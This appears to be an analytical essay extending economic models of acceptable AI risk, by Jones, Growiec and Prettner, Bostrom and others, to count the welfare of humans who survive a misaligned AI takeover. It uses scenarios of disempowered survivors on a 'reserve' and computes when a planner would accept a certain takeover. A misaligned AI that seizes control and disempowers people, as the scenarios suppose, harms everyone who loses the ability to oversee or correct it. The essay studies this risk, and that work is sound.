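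Lowering the discount rate from 1 to −0.45 per cent reduces the threshold for unlimited wealth at γ = 2 from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. If the AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the threshold from 30 to 91 per cent, because the extra years of life count for more too.

Jones points out that the planner in his model is indifferent between a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many people would consider the first much worse and would want a lower threshold than his. This indifference would make it easy to add deaths from a partly lethal takeover to the model, since only the expected share of people killed would matter. But the model would also have to account for what life is like for the survivors.

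The same gap appears when the question is how much to pay for safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, puts American consumption at $56,000, so the $10 million value of a life is worth about 180 years of it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, and spending 1 per cent more on safety would cut that risk by a hundredth of 1 per cent of itself. A rough estimate of what to spend is then

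0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%

of national income. In the full model the best figure is 15.8 per cent under his baseline assumptions, and at least 1 per cent in most of the cases he tries, even if future generations count for nothing. For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of national income to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. The calculation assumes that a catastrophe takes all 180 years away. Anyone who expected to live through it would keep some of them, and would have less reason to pay.

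### What other models leave for the survivors

Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of bare subsistence, and they give life at subsistence the same utility as death:

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

Economic models that count permanent disempowerment as doom in effect also assign zero value to the lives of people who survive under a misaligned AI, however much those people consume.

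The preferred case assumes a curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 per cent and an AI that raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. The planner would then accept at most a 0.28 per cent chance of immediate extinction, or certain extinction at least 196 years after the takeover. These limits are equivalent because, at that discount rate, everything after year 196 carries about 0.28 per cent of the total weight. If extinction would come after 50 years, the planner would accept up to a 1.2 per cent chance of it. If the yearly risk kept rising as people grew richer, the planner would never build the AI.

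Growiec and Prettner also ask what people would pay for safety if AI is coming anyway. Under log utility, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year for ever to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Adding a 10 per cent chance of extinction 50 years later raises the figure to 93.9 per cent. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because in an economy growing by 30 per cent a year, giving up seven eighths of consumption would put people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been.

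At a curvature of 2 and 10 per cent growth, Jones's planner would accept a 4.9 per cent risk, but the planner in the other model would accept less than 0.001 per cent, mainly because that model sets subsistence so low. Its results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, which would mean that someone on Jones's $40,000 a year could survive on less than a dollar a year. With a curvature of 1.5, people today would already have 99.5 per cent of the highest possible utility, so growth could add almost nothing.

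By the same formula, though, a person living on a tenth of today's consumption would have 99 per cent of today's utility. Applied to the survivors of a takeover, Growiec and Prettner's utility function would therefore make most of them nearly as well off as people are now. The model instead assigns them zero utility because it classes disempowerment as doom. That could still be right if permanently losing control of the world were as bad as dying, but the model gives no separate reason to think so.

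The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mostly leaves consumption out and counts the years that people now alive can expect to live. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 left on average. If it succeeds and its medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they have about 1,400. With a probability x that everyone dies at launch, launching gives them more years when

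(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. He compares this to a patient with a fatal heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

Discounting at 3 per cent a year lowers the limit to 44 per cent, because 1,400 expected years are then worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 expected years about 18. Diminishing returns to longer life matter less. Bostrom takes a curvature of 0.26 from health research. Applied to a person's total years, it would make 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times, and the limit would still be 93 per cent. If the AI's medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent without discounting or diminishing returns.

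Unlike Jones, or Growiec and Prettner, Bostrom explicitly allows for survivors. In footnote 21, he suggests reading the probability of doom as the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence arrives. A launch certain to kill half of humanity would then count as a 50 per cent chance of doom. He adds that the tolerable risk of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100 per cent, because a misaligned superintelligence might well leave people alive.

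Footnote 21 accounts for how many people die but not for how the survivors live. If x is the share of people killed, the formula assumes that everyone else has 1,400 years left, the same as if the AI had worked as intended. Survivors might live that long if the AI shared its medicine and could be trusted to keep protecting them. On the reserve, they would have about 37 years left, slightly fewer than the 40 that Bostrom assumes without superintelligence.

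*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) comes closest to modelling the survivors' lives. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, objects that earlier work on growth and AI risk assumes a misaligned AI will harm people. He imagines an AI that gives human welfare no weight but wants something people produce, such as zinc, and can either buy it or steal it.

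People do best when they can punish theft. If they can't, but can move to a rival AI's territory, each AI has to limit what it takes or lose its producers. An AI with no rivals will still leave people some of their output if it is patient, since taking everything would leave less to take later. The worst case for people is an AI with no lasting stake in humanity. They can then threaten to make only what they need to live on, which would leave nothing worth stealing, so the AI does better to pay for goods in advance.

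Human welfare falls at each step, but reaches zero only when the AI has no reason to keep anyone producing. The argument has the same weakness as other hopes for trade, since it needs people to make something that the AI can't make with fewer resources on its own. Thompson also ranks these outcomes without saying how much better one is than another, which a planner needs to know to choose a level of risk.

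### What a survivor's year is worth

This table uses Jones's formulas, and his figure of $40,000 for average consumption, to calculate the missing numbers: the utility of a year of life at different levels of consumption.

| Consumption a year | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 | 6.5 |
| $400,000 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| $40,000 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $20,000 | 5.3 | 5 | 4.5 |
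| $10,000 | 4.6 | 3 | −1.5 |
| $4,000 | 3.7 | −3 | −43.5 |

In the column for γ = 2, an AI that worked perfectly could raise the value of a year of life to at most 7. If a misaligned AI instead left people with what Americans consume today, a year would be worth 6, or 86 per cent of that maximum. With half that consumption, it would be worth 5, or 71 per cent. Most of the value of a year comes from being alive with a moderate income, and abundance adds little.

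The ceiling on utility makes a planner cautious, because there is little to gain and a whole life to lose. It also makes moderately comfortable survival much better than death, but the models leave out this second effect. A planner who assigns zero utility to an American standard of living under a misaligned AI ignores 6 of a possible 7 units.

Under log utility, the same survivors look worse off compared with people in a world where AI succeeds. If that world were 55 times as rich, a year of life there would be worth 10, and a year of American life today is worth only 60 per cent as much. Someone who thinks that great wealth would make life far better should be more willing to gamble on AI, but should also see a takeover that leaves people as they are as a greater loss.

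### The income at which life is worth nothing

In the last two columns, some lives come out worse than death. The zero point is the consumption at which utility is exactly zero. At γ = 2 this happens when 1/c = 7, so c is a seventh of the American average:

$40,000 / 7 ≈ $5,700

At γ = 3 the zero point is about $11,000. Under log utility it is about $100.

The first two figures are not believable. Jones notes that Americans live about 50 times as well as people in the least developed countries, which would put consumption there at around $800 a year. At γ = 2, a year on $800 has a utility of −43, so one such year would cancel out seven average American ones. At γ = 3, it would cancel out more than 200. These values imply that hundreds of millions of people would be better off dead, yet poor people try hard to keep themselves and their children alive.

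This isn't a problem in Jones's own models, where consumption starts at the American average and only rises, so the formula is never applied to a poor person. He remarks that poor people would accept bigger gambles for a higher standard of living, which sounds reasonable. But at γ = 2, the formula also implies that someone living on $5,000 a year should prefer certain death to continuing to live on that amount.

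The choice of γ matters a lot for survivors, because many of them might be poor. Suppose the average person in the world consumes a quarter as much as the average American, and people on the reserve live about as well as the average person does today. A year on the reserve would then be worth 3 at γ = 2 and −1.5 at γ = 3. A planner using γ = 3 would conclude that extinction was better than the reserve, although life there is much like ordinary life now. A year in the shelter would be worth −33 even at γ = 2.

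The zero point also depends on the estimate of American consumption. If we use the later estimate of $56,000 and keep the $10 million value of a life, a year of life is worth about 4.5 years of consumption instead of six. The zero point then rises from $5,700 to about $10,000 at γ = 2, and from $11,000 to nearly $18,000 at γ = 3. It rises even though the lives of the poor haven't changed, because Americans are richer relative to the value they put on their own lives.

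The problem is that the formula has only one constant, ū. Jones sets it to match what Americans pay to avoid death, so the curvature alone determines the level of consumption at which life stops being worth living. We could instead choose the curvature to get a more sensible zero point. At γ = 1.2, the zero point is just under $800 a year, the ceiling is 11, and an American life today is still valued at 6. Jones's threshold for 10 per cent growth rises to about 20 per cent, four times what it is at γ = 2.

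Even under that calibration, the lives of the world's poorest people have roughly no value. It also relies on a curvature below the 1.5 that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic for attitudes to risk. To avoid a high zero point, they put it at almost no consumption, but this makes a tenth of today's income nearly as good as all of it. The evidence behind all these curves comes from people with ordinary incomes making ordinary choices, so we can learn very little from it about how bad extreme poverty is.

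These problems are minor for survivors with at least half of what Americans have now, because all three of Jones's curves give them values between 4.5 and 6 or more. For survivors on a few thousand dollars, whether the takeover rates as better or worse than extinction depends on the choice of curve. A negative value at that level should make us doubt the curve before we conclude that such a life is not worth living.

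### Adding safety and freedom

Safety fits into Jones's framework without any new assumptions. If consumption stays constant, the value of a person's remaining life is the utility of a year divided by the discount rate plus the chance of dying each year. For an average American, with Jones's 1 per cent for each, this is

6 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 300

Suppose a misaligned AI lets people live like this, but there is an extra 1 per cent chance each year that it changes or fails and they die. The value falls to 6 / 0.03, or 200. At γ = 2, people would lose the same amount if their consumption dropped by two thirds, to about $13,300, with no change in safety. If the AI was reliable and halved mortality, the value would rise to 400, more than the 350 they would get from unlimited wealth at today's mortality.

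When utility is negative, each extra year of life makes a person worse off, so an AI that stopped people in a shelter from ageing would be harming them. That may be true of a life of constant pain, but we can't infer from a formula fitted to American wages that it is true of a life in poverty.

Freedom is harder to include. Bostrom gives life before superintelligence a quality weight q₀ and life after a successful launch a weight q₁, and multiplies each by the number of years. The highest acceptable risk is then

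1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after. If success made life twice as good as well as much longer, his 97 per cent limit would rise to nearly 99 per cent. A planner could use a third weight for life under a misaligned AI. A weight of a half would cut an American standard of living from 6 to 3, which at γ = 2 is as bad as losing three quarters of one's income.

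Multiplying a year's value by a weight for lost freedom gives absurd results below the zero point. If a year is worth −1.5, a weight of a half makes it −0.75, which implies that losing freedom makes a bad life better. Subtracting a fixed amount for the loss of freedom would be safer. This also moves the zero point. At γ = 2, subtracting 2 would raise it from $5,700 to $8,000, so a person with an income of $8,000 would be indifferent between death and life under the AI.

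None of these models estimates how large the weight or the subtraction should be. Bostrom's weights are illustrative, and he doesn't apply them to life after a takeover. Surveys that link freedom to life satisfaction don't determine either size, because they don't measure the level of satisfaction at which life becomes worth living.

Economic models could use a method from health research, which asks people how much time they would give up to live in better health. If someone would accept nine years in good health instead of ten in their present state, that state has a weight of 0.9. In a study Bostrom cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Those patients therefore gave life as a sick old person in hospital a weight of at least 11/12, or about 0.92.

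The people who made decisions on those patients' behalf overestimated how much time the patients would give up. Patients who were still alive a year later had become even less willing to trade. Researchers could ask people a similar question about living under an AI that they couldn't remove, but respondents, like the patients' relatives, would be imagining a life they hadn't lived. If the same bias applied, they would give that life too low a weight.

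## How a nonzero payoff changes the acceptable risk

A planner can accept a higher chance of takeover if people would survive it with lives worth living than if everyone would die. The size of the increase depends mostly on how many people would survive. It may be tiny, or it may be so large that the planner would accept a takeover even if it were certain to happen.

### A formula for three outcomes

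Suppose a planner can either build an AI or leave it alone. Let A be welfare if the AI works as intended, B welfare if nobody builds it, and M welfare if it is misaligned and takes over. All three are averages over everyone alive at the start, and anyone the takeover kills counts as zero from then on. If the chance of a takeover is δ, building the AI is better when

(1 − δ)A + δM > B

The acceptable-risk threshold is the δ at which the two sides are equal:

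δ* = (A − B) / (A − M)

The top of the fraction is what people gain if the AI works. The bottom is what they lose if it takes over instead.

If a takeover kills everyone, M is zero and the threshold is Jones's, (A − B)/A. If people survive and M is positive, his threshold is multiplied by A/(A − M). It therefore rises by a ninth if M is a tenth of A, and doubles if M is half of A. If M is as high as B, the planner would build even an AI that was certain to take over, since people would be no worse off than without it.

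The closest published case is Growiec and Prettner's scenario of an AI that serves people well for 50 years and then causes their extinction. M is the welfare of those 50 years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, M is about 78 per cent of A, so the multiplier is about 4.5 and the planner's limit rises from 0.28 per cent for immediate extinction to about 1.2 per cent for delayed extinction. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, M is only 39 per cent of A, and the limit rises from 0.22 to 0.35 per cent.

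Their results also include a case in which M reaches B. With log utility, a 3 per cent discount rate and 30 per cent growth, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 42 years after the takeover. But in this scenario, the AI still works for people until they go extinct. Survivors of a misaligned AI would probably live less well, but might live longer.

### Adding survivors to Jones's model

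In Jones's model with γ = 2, an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year gives A ≈ 341.7 and B = 325. His threshold is (A − B) / A = 16.7 / 341.7, or 4.9 per cent. He gives survivors no separate value, so the thresholds with survivors below are new calculations from his formulas.

Suppose the survivors live on $40,000 a year, today's American average in his model, with today's mortality and no further growth. Each survivor's remaining life is then worth 6 / 0.02, or 300. If half of humanity survives, M is 150 and

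δ* = 16.7 / (341.7 − 150) ≈ 8.7%

The table repeats this for other curvatures, survival shares and effects on mortality.

| | Nobody survives | Half survive | Three quarters survive | Everyone survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 3.5% | 6.2% | 27% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 8.7% | 14% | 40% |
| Log utility | 36% | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| γ = 2, aligned AI halves mortality | 29% | 43% | 57% | 84% |
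| γ = 2, either AI halves mortality | 29% | 52% | 84% | Any risk |

The curvature of utility, γ, affects the acceptable risk more than the share of humanity that survives does, unless nearly everyone lives. A planner with γ = 3 who expects half of humanity to survive still accepts less risk than one with γ = 2 who expects extinction.

If even a misaligned AI provides medicine that halves mortality, a survivor's remaining life is worth 6 / 0.015, or 400, compared with 325 without AI. M then exceeds B if more than about 81 per cent of people survive. This requires the AI to keep sharing its medicine with the people it has overthrown.

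The threshold also depends on what would happen without the AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds ordinary 2 per cent growth to Jones's first model, in which the economy stops growing when people switch the AI off. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. Jones's second model already includes 2 per cent growth without AI, but safer AI tools might produce more. If they raised growth to 4 per cent, B would be about 333. The threshold with half of humanity surviving would then be 4.3 per cent, which is below Jones's original limit for certain death.

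Other changes make A larger. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) supposes that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year. The acceptable risk of extinction is then 52 per cent if welfare rises in proportion to population, 36 per cent if it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 per cent under a still more cautious rule. The choice of rule changes the acceptable risk more than sixfold, while survival worth half of A would only double it.

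harsimony also warns that a rule designed for a single decision can be ruinous if people apply it repeatedly. Suppose society faced ten separate gambles and took a 4.9 per cent risk each time. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 39 per cent. At 8.7 per cent each time, it would be 60 per cent. A planner who expected to build many generations of dangerous AI would need to set a limit for all of them together.

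### More takeovers but not more deaths

If some people survive a takeover, δ is still the chance of a takeover, but it no longer equals each person's chance of dying in one. A planner who accepts an 8.7 per cent chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity accepts an expected death toll of about 4.3 per cent, slightly less than the 4.9 per cent in Jones's original case. If three quarters survive, the planner accepts a 14 per cent chance of a takeover, but expected deaths fall to 3.6 per cent.

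Expected deaths fall because the survivors also miss the growth that a successful AI would have brought, and the planner has to count that loss along with the deaths. If the survivors lived just as well as people under an aligned AI, as in Bostrom's reading, where doom means the share of people killed, the threshold would be 9.8 per cent if half survived, and expected deaths would stay at 4.9 per cent.

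Whether the prospect of survivors makes the gamble look better therefore depends on whether the planner starts from the chance of a takeover or the chance of death. A planner who is sure that the chance of a takeover is 7 per cent should refuse if everyone would die and accept if half would live. Now suppose the planner starts from a 4.6 per cent chance of dying because of AI. If takeovers kill everyone, the chance of a takeover is also 4.6 per cent, which is below the limit for that case. If they kill half of humanity, the chance of a takeover is 9.2 per cent, which is above the limit of 8.7 per cent. In the second case, the planner faces the same chance of death plus a 4.6 per cent chance of surviving in a poorer world.

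Anyone comparing a published estimate of the chance of extinction with the higher threshold must likewise convert it into a chance of takeover first.

### Survival share and living standards

The next table keeps γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth, and varies the number of survivors and what each consumes.

| Survivor's consumption a year | A quarter survive | Half survive | Three quarters survive | Everyone survives |
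|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5.5% | 6.3% | 7.3% | 8.7% |
| $20,000 | 6.0% | 7.7% | 11% | 18% |
| $40,000 | 6.3% | 8.7% | 14% | 40% |
| $400,000 | 6.5% | 9.9% | 20% | Any risk |

If half of humanity survives on $40,000 a year, making the survivors ten times as rich raises the threshold by only about one percentage point. Saving another quarter of humanity instead raises it by more than five points. Extra income adds little because utility at $40,000 is already close to its maximum, while each additional survivor adds the utility of a whole life.

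Cutting survivors' consumption from $40,000 to $10,000 a year halves the value of each survivor's life, so it lowers the threshold as much as halving the number of survivors. Below about $5,700 a year, the formula gives survivors negative welfare, so each additional survivor makes the planner more cautious.

If half of humanity ended up in the shelter described earlier, where people live on a tenth of today's world average, the threshold at γ = 2 would be 2.6 per cent, roughly half of what it is for extinction. Under log utility, life in the same shelter is slightly better than death, so the threshold rises from 36 to 38 per cent. The difference depends more on the two utility curves than on the shelter, and neither curve was fitted to people living on $1,000 a year.

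People on the reserve consume today's world average and face an extra 0.5 per cent chance each year of dying because the AI changes or fails. With Jones's ordinary mortality, such a life is worth 3 / 0.025, or 120. If half of humanity lived like this, the threshold would be 5.9 per cent, only one percentage point above the threshold for extinction. Most people today live on roughly what the reserve provides or less, so using an American standard for survivors is generous.

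The rich but powerless survivors don't have this problem, because their long lives are worth about 322 each even with a 1 per cent yearly risk from the AI. But if a misaligned AI can cure ageing, an aligned one presumably can too. That raises A to about 658 and the threshold to 51 per cent if misalignment means extinction, or 67 per cent if half of humanity survives as rich but powerless people. Most of the planner's willingness to gamble would therefore come from the cure rather than from the survivors.

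Consumption and lifespan also leave out much of what people would mind about a takeover. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly argues that consumption, utility and survival in growth models do not specify what a good life after advanced AI would contain. In Jones's formula, survivors whose consumption grew by 2 per cent a year would be as well off as people who had never built the AI, so the planner would not object to a takeover that killed nobody and maintained that growth.

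Subtracting an illustrative 2 from the value of every year for lost freedom would reduce the value of a survivor's life at $40,000 from 300 to 200. If everyone survived the takeover but there was no growth, the threshold would then fall from 40 to 12 per cent. An extra 1 per cent chance of death each year would alone have the same effect. With both, the threshold would be 8 per cent, even though the takeover itself killed nobody.

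### When nearly everyone survives

The threshold is most sensitive to M when M is close to B. In Jones's model, raising M from 0 to 10 raises the threshold from 4.9 to 5.0 per cent. Raising M from 300 to 310 raises it from 40 to 53 per cent, and when M is 325 the threshold reaches 100 per cent. An 8 per cent error in the value of the survivors' lives could therefore determine whether the planner accepts a takeover that is certain to happen.

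When everyone survives at today's consumption, the value of being alive cancels out of the calculation. At γ = 2, the successful AI is worth 16.7 more than having no AI and 41.7 more than a takeover, and both differences come entirely from growth. The threshold is the first difference divided by the second, or 40 per cent, and it would be the same whether Americans valued a year of life at six years of consumption or sixty.

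The acceptable risk changes even more abruptly in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case. Their formula also works if survivors live at today's consumption, although they do not apply it that way. The highest risk the planner accepts is then 0.28 per cent if nobody survives, 0.56 per cent if half do, and 2.7 per cent if nine people in ten do. It rises to 20 per cent if 99 in 100 survive and 73 per cent if everyone does. Growth adds so little to utility in this model that almost any deaths outweigh it, but if nobody dies, the planner has little to lose.

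If survivors live no better than people would under an aligned AI, and no more than half of humanity survives on average, M is at most half of A, so the threshold can at most double. A limit of 0.28 per cent would rise to no more than 0.56 per cent, so a planner who would have refused a 10 per cent risk should still refuse it. If only 7 per cent survive, which follows from the view that few AIs would have any motive to spare people, Jones's threshold rises from 4.9 to 5.2 per cent.

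When it is uncertain how many people would survive a takeover, the threshold should be calculated from the expected value of M. Suppose a takeover is equally likely to spare everyone or no one. The expected value of M is then 150, which gives a threshold of 8.7 per cent. Averaging the thresholds for the two cases, 40 per cent if everyone is spared and 4.9 per cent if no one is, would give 22 per cent. This average gives far too much weight to the hopeful case, because the threshold rises so steeply there. A committee could make the same mistake by averaging its members' limits after each had assumed a different survival share.

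### Counting years of life

Bostrom's model uses expected years of life, which makes the calculation simpler. A is 1,400 years and B is 40. If half of humanity survives a takeover with 40 years left each, M is 20, and

δ* = (1,400 − 40) / (1,400 − 20) ≈ 98.6%

Without survivors, the limit was already 97 per cent, so it had little room to rise, and 20 years are worth very little compared with 1,400. Allowing for survivors raises the limit more when the possible gain from AI is smaller. If the AI's medicine would give people only 60 more years, the limit rises from 33 to 50 per cent. In the 1,400-year case, if future years are discounted at 3 per cent a year, allowing for survivors raises the limit from 44 to 61 per cent.

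Bostrom's remark that the tolerable risk could plausibly be 100 per cent requires M to reach 40 years. M would reach 40 years if everyone survived with their present life expectancy, or if the AI killed 34 of every 35 people and gave the survivor 1,400 years. The total number of years is the same in both cases, but most people would see an enormous difference between them. Because the formula adds up years, one person's extra centuries can make up for the deaths of 34 others, and the formula sets no limit on such trade-offs.

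The rich but powerless survivors, with 95 years left each, are a less extreme case. If half of humanity lived like that, M would be 47.5 years. That is above B, so a planner choosing between launching now and never launching would launch even if takeover were certain.

That doesn't mean the planner should hurry. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If people's yearly chance of death is m₀ before a launch and m₁ after a successful one, and the risk of catastrophe falls at rate r, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

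(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the planner should launch when the risk falls to 18.6 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, this takes 9.4 years.

Allowing for survivors multiplies this launch risk by A/(A − M), the same factor as before. If half of humanity survives with 95 years each, the planner should launch when the risk falls to 19.3 per cent, after 9.0 years. This planner would accept any risk rather than give up the AI for ever, but should still wait nearly as long as one who expected extinction, because success is worth more than 1,350 years per person more than a takeover. The wait shortens substantially only if survival is much better. If half of humanity survived with the full 1,400 years each, the planner should launch at a risk of 37 per cent, after 2.8 years.

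### What safety is still worth

Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of A − M, so the value of prevention falls as M rises. In Jones's model at γ = 2, that reduction is worth 3.4 units of welfare if everyone would die and 1.9 if half would survive at today's American standard of living. Safety work is therefore worth 44 per cent less in the second case.

Willingness to pay can fall by less than this. Under log utility, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption for ever to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The same method gives 79 per cent if half of humanity would survive at today's consumption, and 63 per cent if everyone would. In the last case the planner is giving up consumption only to avoid stagnation, which is a large loss in a model where the alternative is 30 per cent growth for ever.

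If a catastrophe would leave survivors, an already close case for pausing AI development also becomes weaker. Houlden considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause raises welfare only when the curvature of utility is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, the gain is 3.27 per cent of the value of the future. With survivors, the pause would prevent a smaller loss but delay growth by just as much, so fewer pauses would be worthwhile.

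A planner could also try to make takeovers less deadly. If the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent, raising the survival share from a half to three quarters adds 7.5 units of expected welfare in Jones's model. Lowering the chance of a takeover by 3.9 percentage points would add the same amount. Nobody knows which would be easier, but in a model that sets M to zero, making takeovers less deadly adds no welfare.

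### Comparing the thresholds with estimates of the risk

A threshold for takeover requires an estimate of the chance of losing control, whether or not people die. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines catastrophe this way. The paper takes its main numbers from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group's worked example puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if development continues at full speed. This estimate covers the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything.

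A planner with log utility would accept a 75 per cent risk only if about 94 per cent of people survived at today's American standard of living. At γ = 2, the planner would reject that risk even if everyone survived at that standard.

Gan also models a lab that first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then resumes development. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its safety limit and deadline. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan doesn't convert one figure into the other.

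The value given to survivors could decide whether an 8 per cent risk of takeover is acceptable. At γ = 2, the planner rejects that risk if a takeover kills everyone but narrowly accepts it if half of humanity survives on $40,000 a year. If the survivors live on $20,000 instead, the highest acceptable risk is 7.7 per cent, so the planner rejects 8 per cent. A planner with log utility accepts the 8 per cent risk in all three cases, and one with γ = 3 rejects it in all three.

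The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting each company to a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed at this limit for 18 months would run a total risk of about 16 per cent. If that catastrophe were a takeover, a planner with γ = 2 would accept the risk only if about 80 per cent of people survived at today's American standard of living. These comparisons are rough because Jones's planner chooses between building the AI and never building it, while a regulator would usually choose how fast companies build it. A slower path that reduced the risk further could be better than either option.

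## Whose welfare counts in setting the threshold

The thresholds so far come from adding up the welfare of people alive when the AI arrives. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which survivors could have any quality of life that fairly meagre resources can provide, but would hold only a tiny part of what humanity might have had. A planner who cares about the people now alive would consider this close to success, while one who wants humanity to fill the galaxies would consider it close to extinction.

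### People alive today

A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. In Jones's model at γ = 2, a survivor with an American standard of living and today's mortality keeps 300 of the 342 units of welfare that a successful AI would have provided. Most of what these people have at stake is therefore staying alive, so their survival can raise the threshold a great deal.

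People alive today also care about what happens after they die. The mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence leaves this out. Bostrom considers people's concern for one another, but only among the living. He expects these concerns to roughly cancel out, because grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would accept some haste for their grandparents'.

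A planner can include what living people care about beyond their own lives without counting anyone who doesn't exist yet. Suppose, for illustration, that each person now alive would regard the end of humanity as a loss of 100 units, on top of their own death. At γ = 2, the acceptable risk then rises from 3.8 per cent if a takeover kills everyone to 8.7 per cent if it always kills half of humanity. If people instead attach the 100-unit loss to the end of human self-government, any takeover causes it, and the acceptable risk with half surviving is only 5.7 per cent.

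### The resources people direct

Some people think the value of the future grows in proportion to the resources that humans direct, because twice as many stars could support twice as many good lives. If an aligned AI would give humanity everything within reach and survivors of a takeover would hold a billionth, M is a billionth of A. The threshold formula then multiplies the acceptable risk by

A / (A − M) = 1 / (1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 1.000000001

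A limit of 5 per cent becomes 5.000000005 per cent. This assumes that nothing the AI does with the rest has any value.

The limit may be far below 5 per cent. Bostrom (2003) argued that delaying the settlement of space wastes an enormous number of possible lives, but that utilitarians should still put safety before speed. At Ord's rate of loss, one part in five billion a year, waiting a century loses only one part in 50 million. If a century of research would make AI completely safe, a planner who wanted to settle as many galaxies as possible should refuse to launch today if the risk were any higher than that, whether or not a takeover would leave survivors.

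There is one exception, which arises if humanity would stay on Earth forever without the AI. Even a billionth of the reachable universe would then be a vast improvement, since those twenty galaxies emit about 10²⁰ times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun. A planner who counted only resources would prefer a guaranteed takeover to no AI, provided the AI handed the galaxies over.

The result also depends on value rising in proportion to resources. If value instead rose with the logarithm of resources, and was zero for a civilisation with only Earth's sunlight, survivors with a billionth of all resources would have about 69 per cent of the value of having them all. The acceptable risk would then more than triple if humanity always survived with that share.

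### Later generations

A planner could also count everyone who will ever live on Earth and ignore other galaxies. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on this planet. With eight billion people alive at a time, each living 80 years, that would take 100 million years.

Over such a long time, faster growth is worth very little, because people would get rich anyway. At γ = 2, with no discounting and a stable population, growing at 10 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent adds 40 units for each of the eight billion places in the population. A hundred million years at the maximum of 7 units a year is worth 700 million units per place. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is therefore 40 in 700 million, or one in 17.5 million. Curing ageing doesn't raise this limit, because if the population is fixed,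 longer lives mean fewer births.

A bigger risk from AI would be worth taking if AI protected humanity from other dangers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives this reason for accepting up to a 2 per cent chance that AI causes extinction, a limit he calls his Faust parameter. Suppose that a successful AI would remove a 2 per cent chance of something else ending humanity soon. If A is 1, then B is 0.98, and if every takeover kills everyone, the threshold is 2 per cent.

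Now suppose, as Greenblatt estimates, that humanity survives three takeovers in four. Survivors and their descendants live as well as Americans do now, which at γ = 2 is worth six sevenths of the maximum, and the AI protects them for the full 100 million years. If the population recovers, M is 0.75 × 6/7, or about 0.64, and

δ* = (1 − 0.98) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 5.6%

Greenblatt also expects about 35 per cent of people to die in the takeovers that humanity survives. For this planner, those deaths hardly affect the result and matter much less than the chance of extinction, because they are so few compared with all the lives that follow.

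The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. If only the present generation counts, nearly all the loss comes from the first 99 per cent of deaths. If all generations count equally, he argued, most of it comes from the last 1 per cent. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, point out that this second conclusion requires the population to recover from the 99 per cent catastrophe, which it does in only one of the three standard economic models of fertility they examine.

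In that model, limited natural resources hold the population down. Survivors have more resources each, so they have more children until the population reaches its old limit. In another, social norms fix the size of families, so the population never makes up its losses. In the last, a shortage of workers raises wages, so parents give up more income for time spent on children. As Alexandrie and Eden calibrate it, this last model amplifies large losses. The effect is strongest for an initial loss of about 35 per cent, which leads to a long-run loss nearly 2.4 times as large. They offer this only as evidence that such amplification is possible. The table applies each model to takeovers that kill 35 per cent of people.

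| What happens to the population | Long-run size compared with no takeover | Acceptable risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers completely | 100% | 5.6% |
| Never makes up the loss | 65% | 3.4% |
| Keeps falling behind | About 16% | 2.2% |

The AI would decide how much land people on the reserve had. The resource model fits that case best, and it implies that the size of the reserve would matter more to later generations than how many people the AI killed when it took over.

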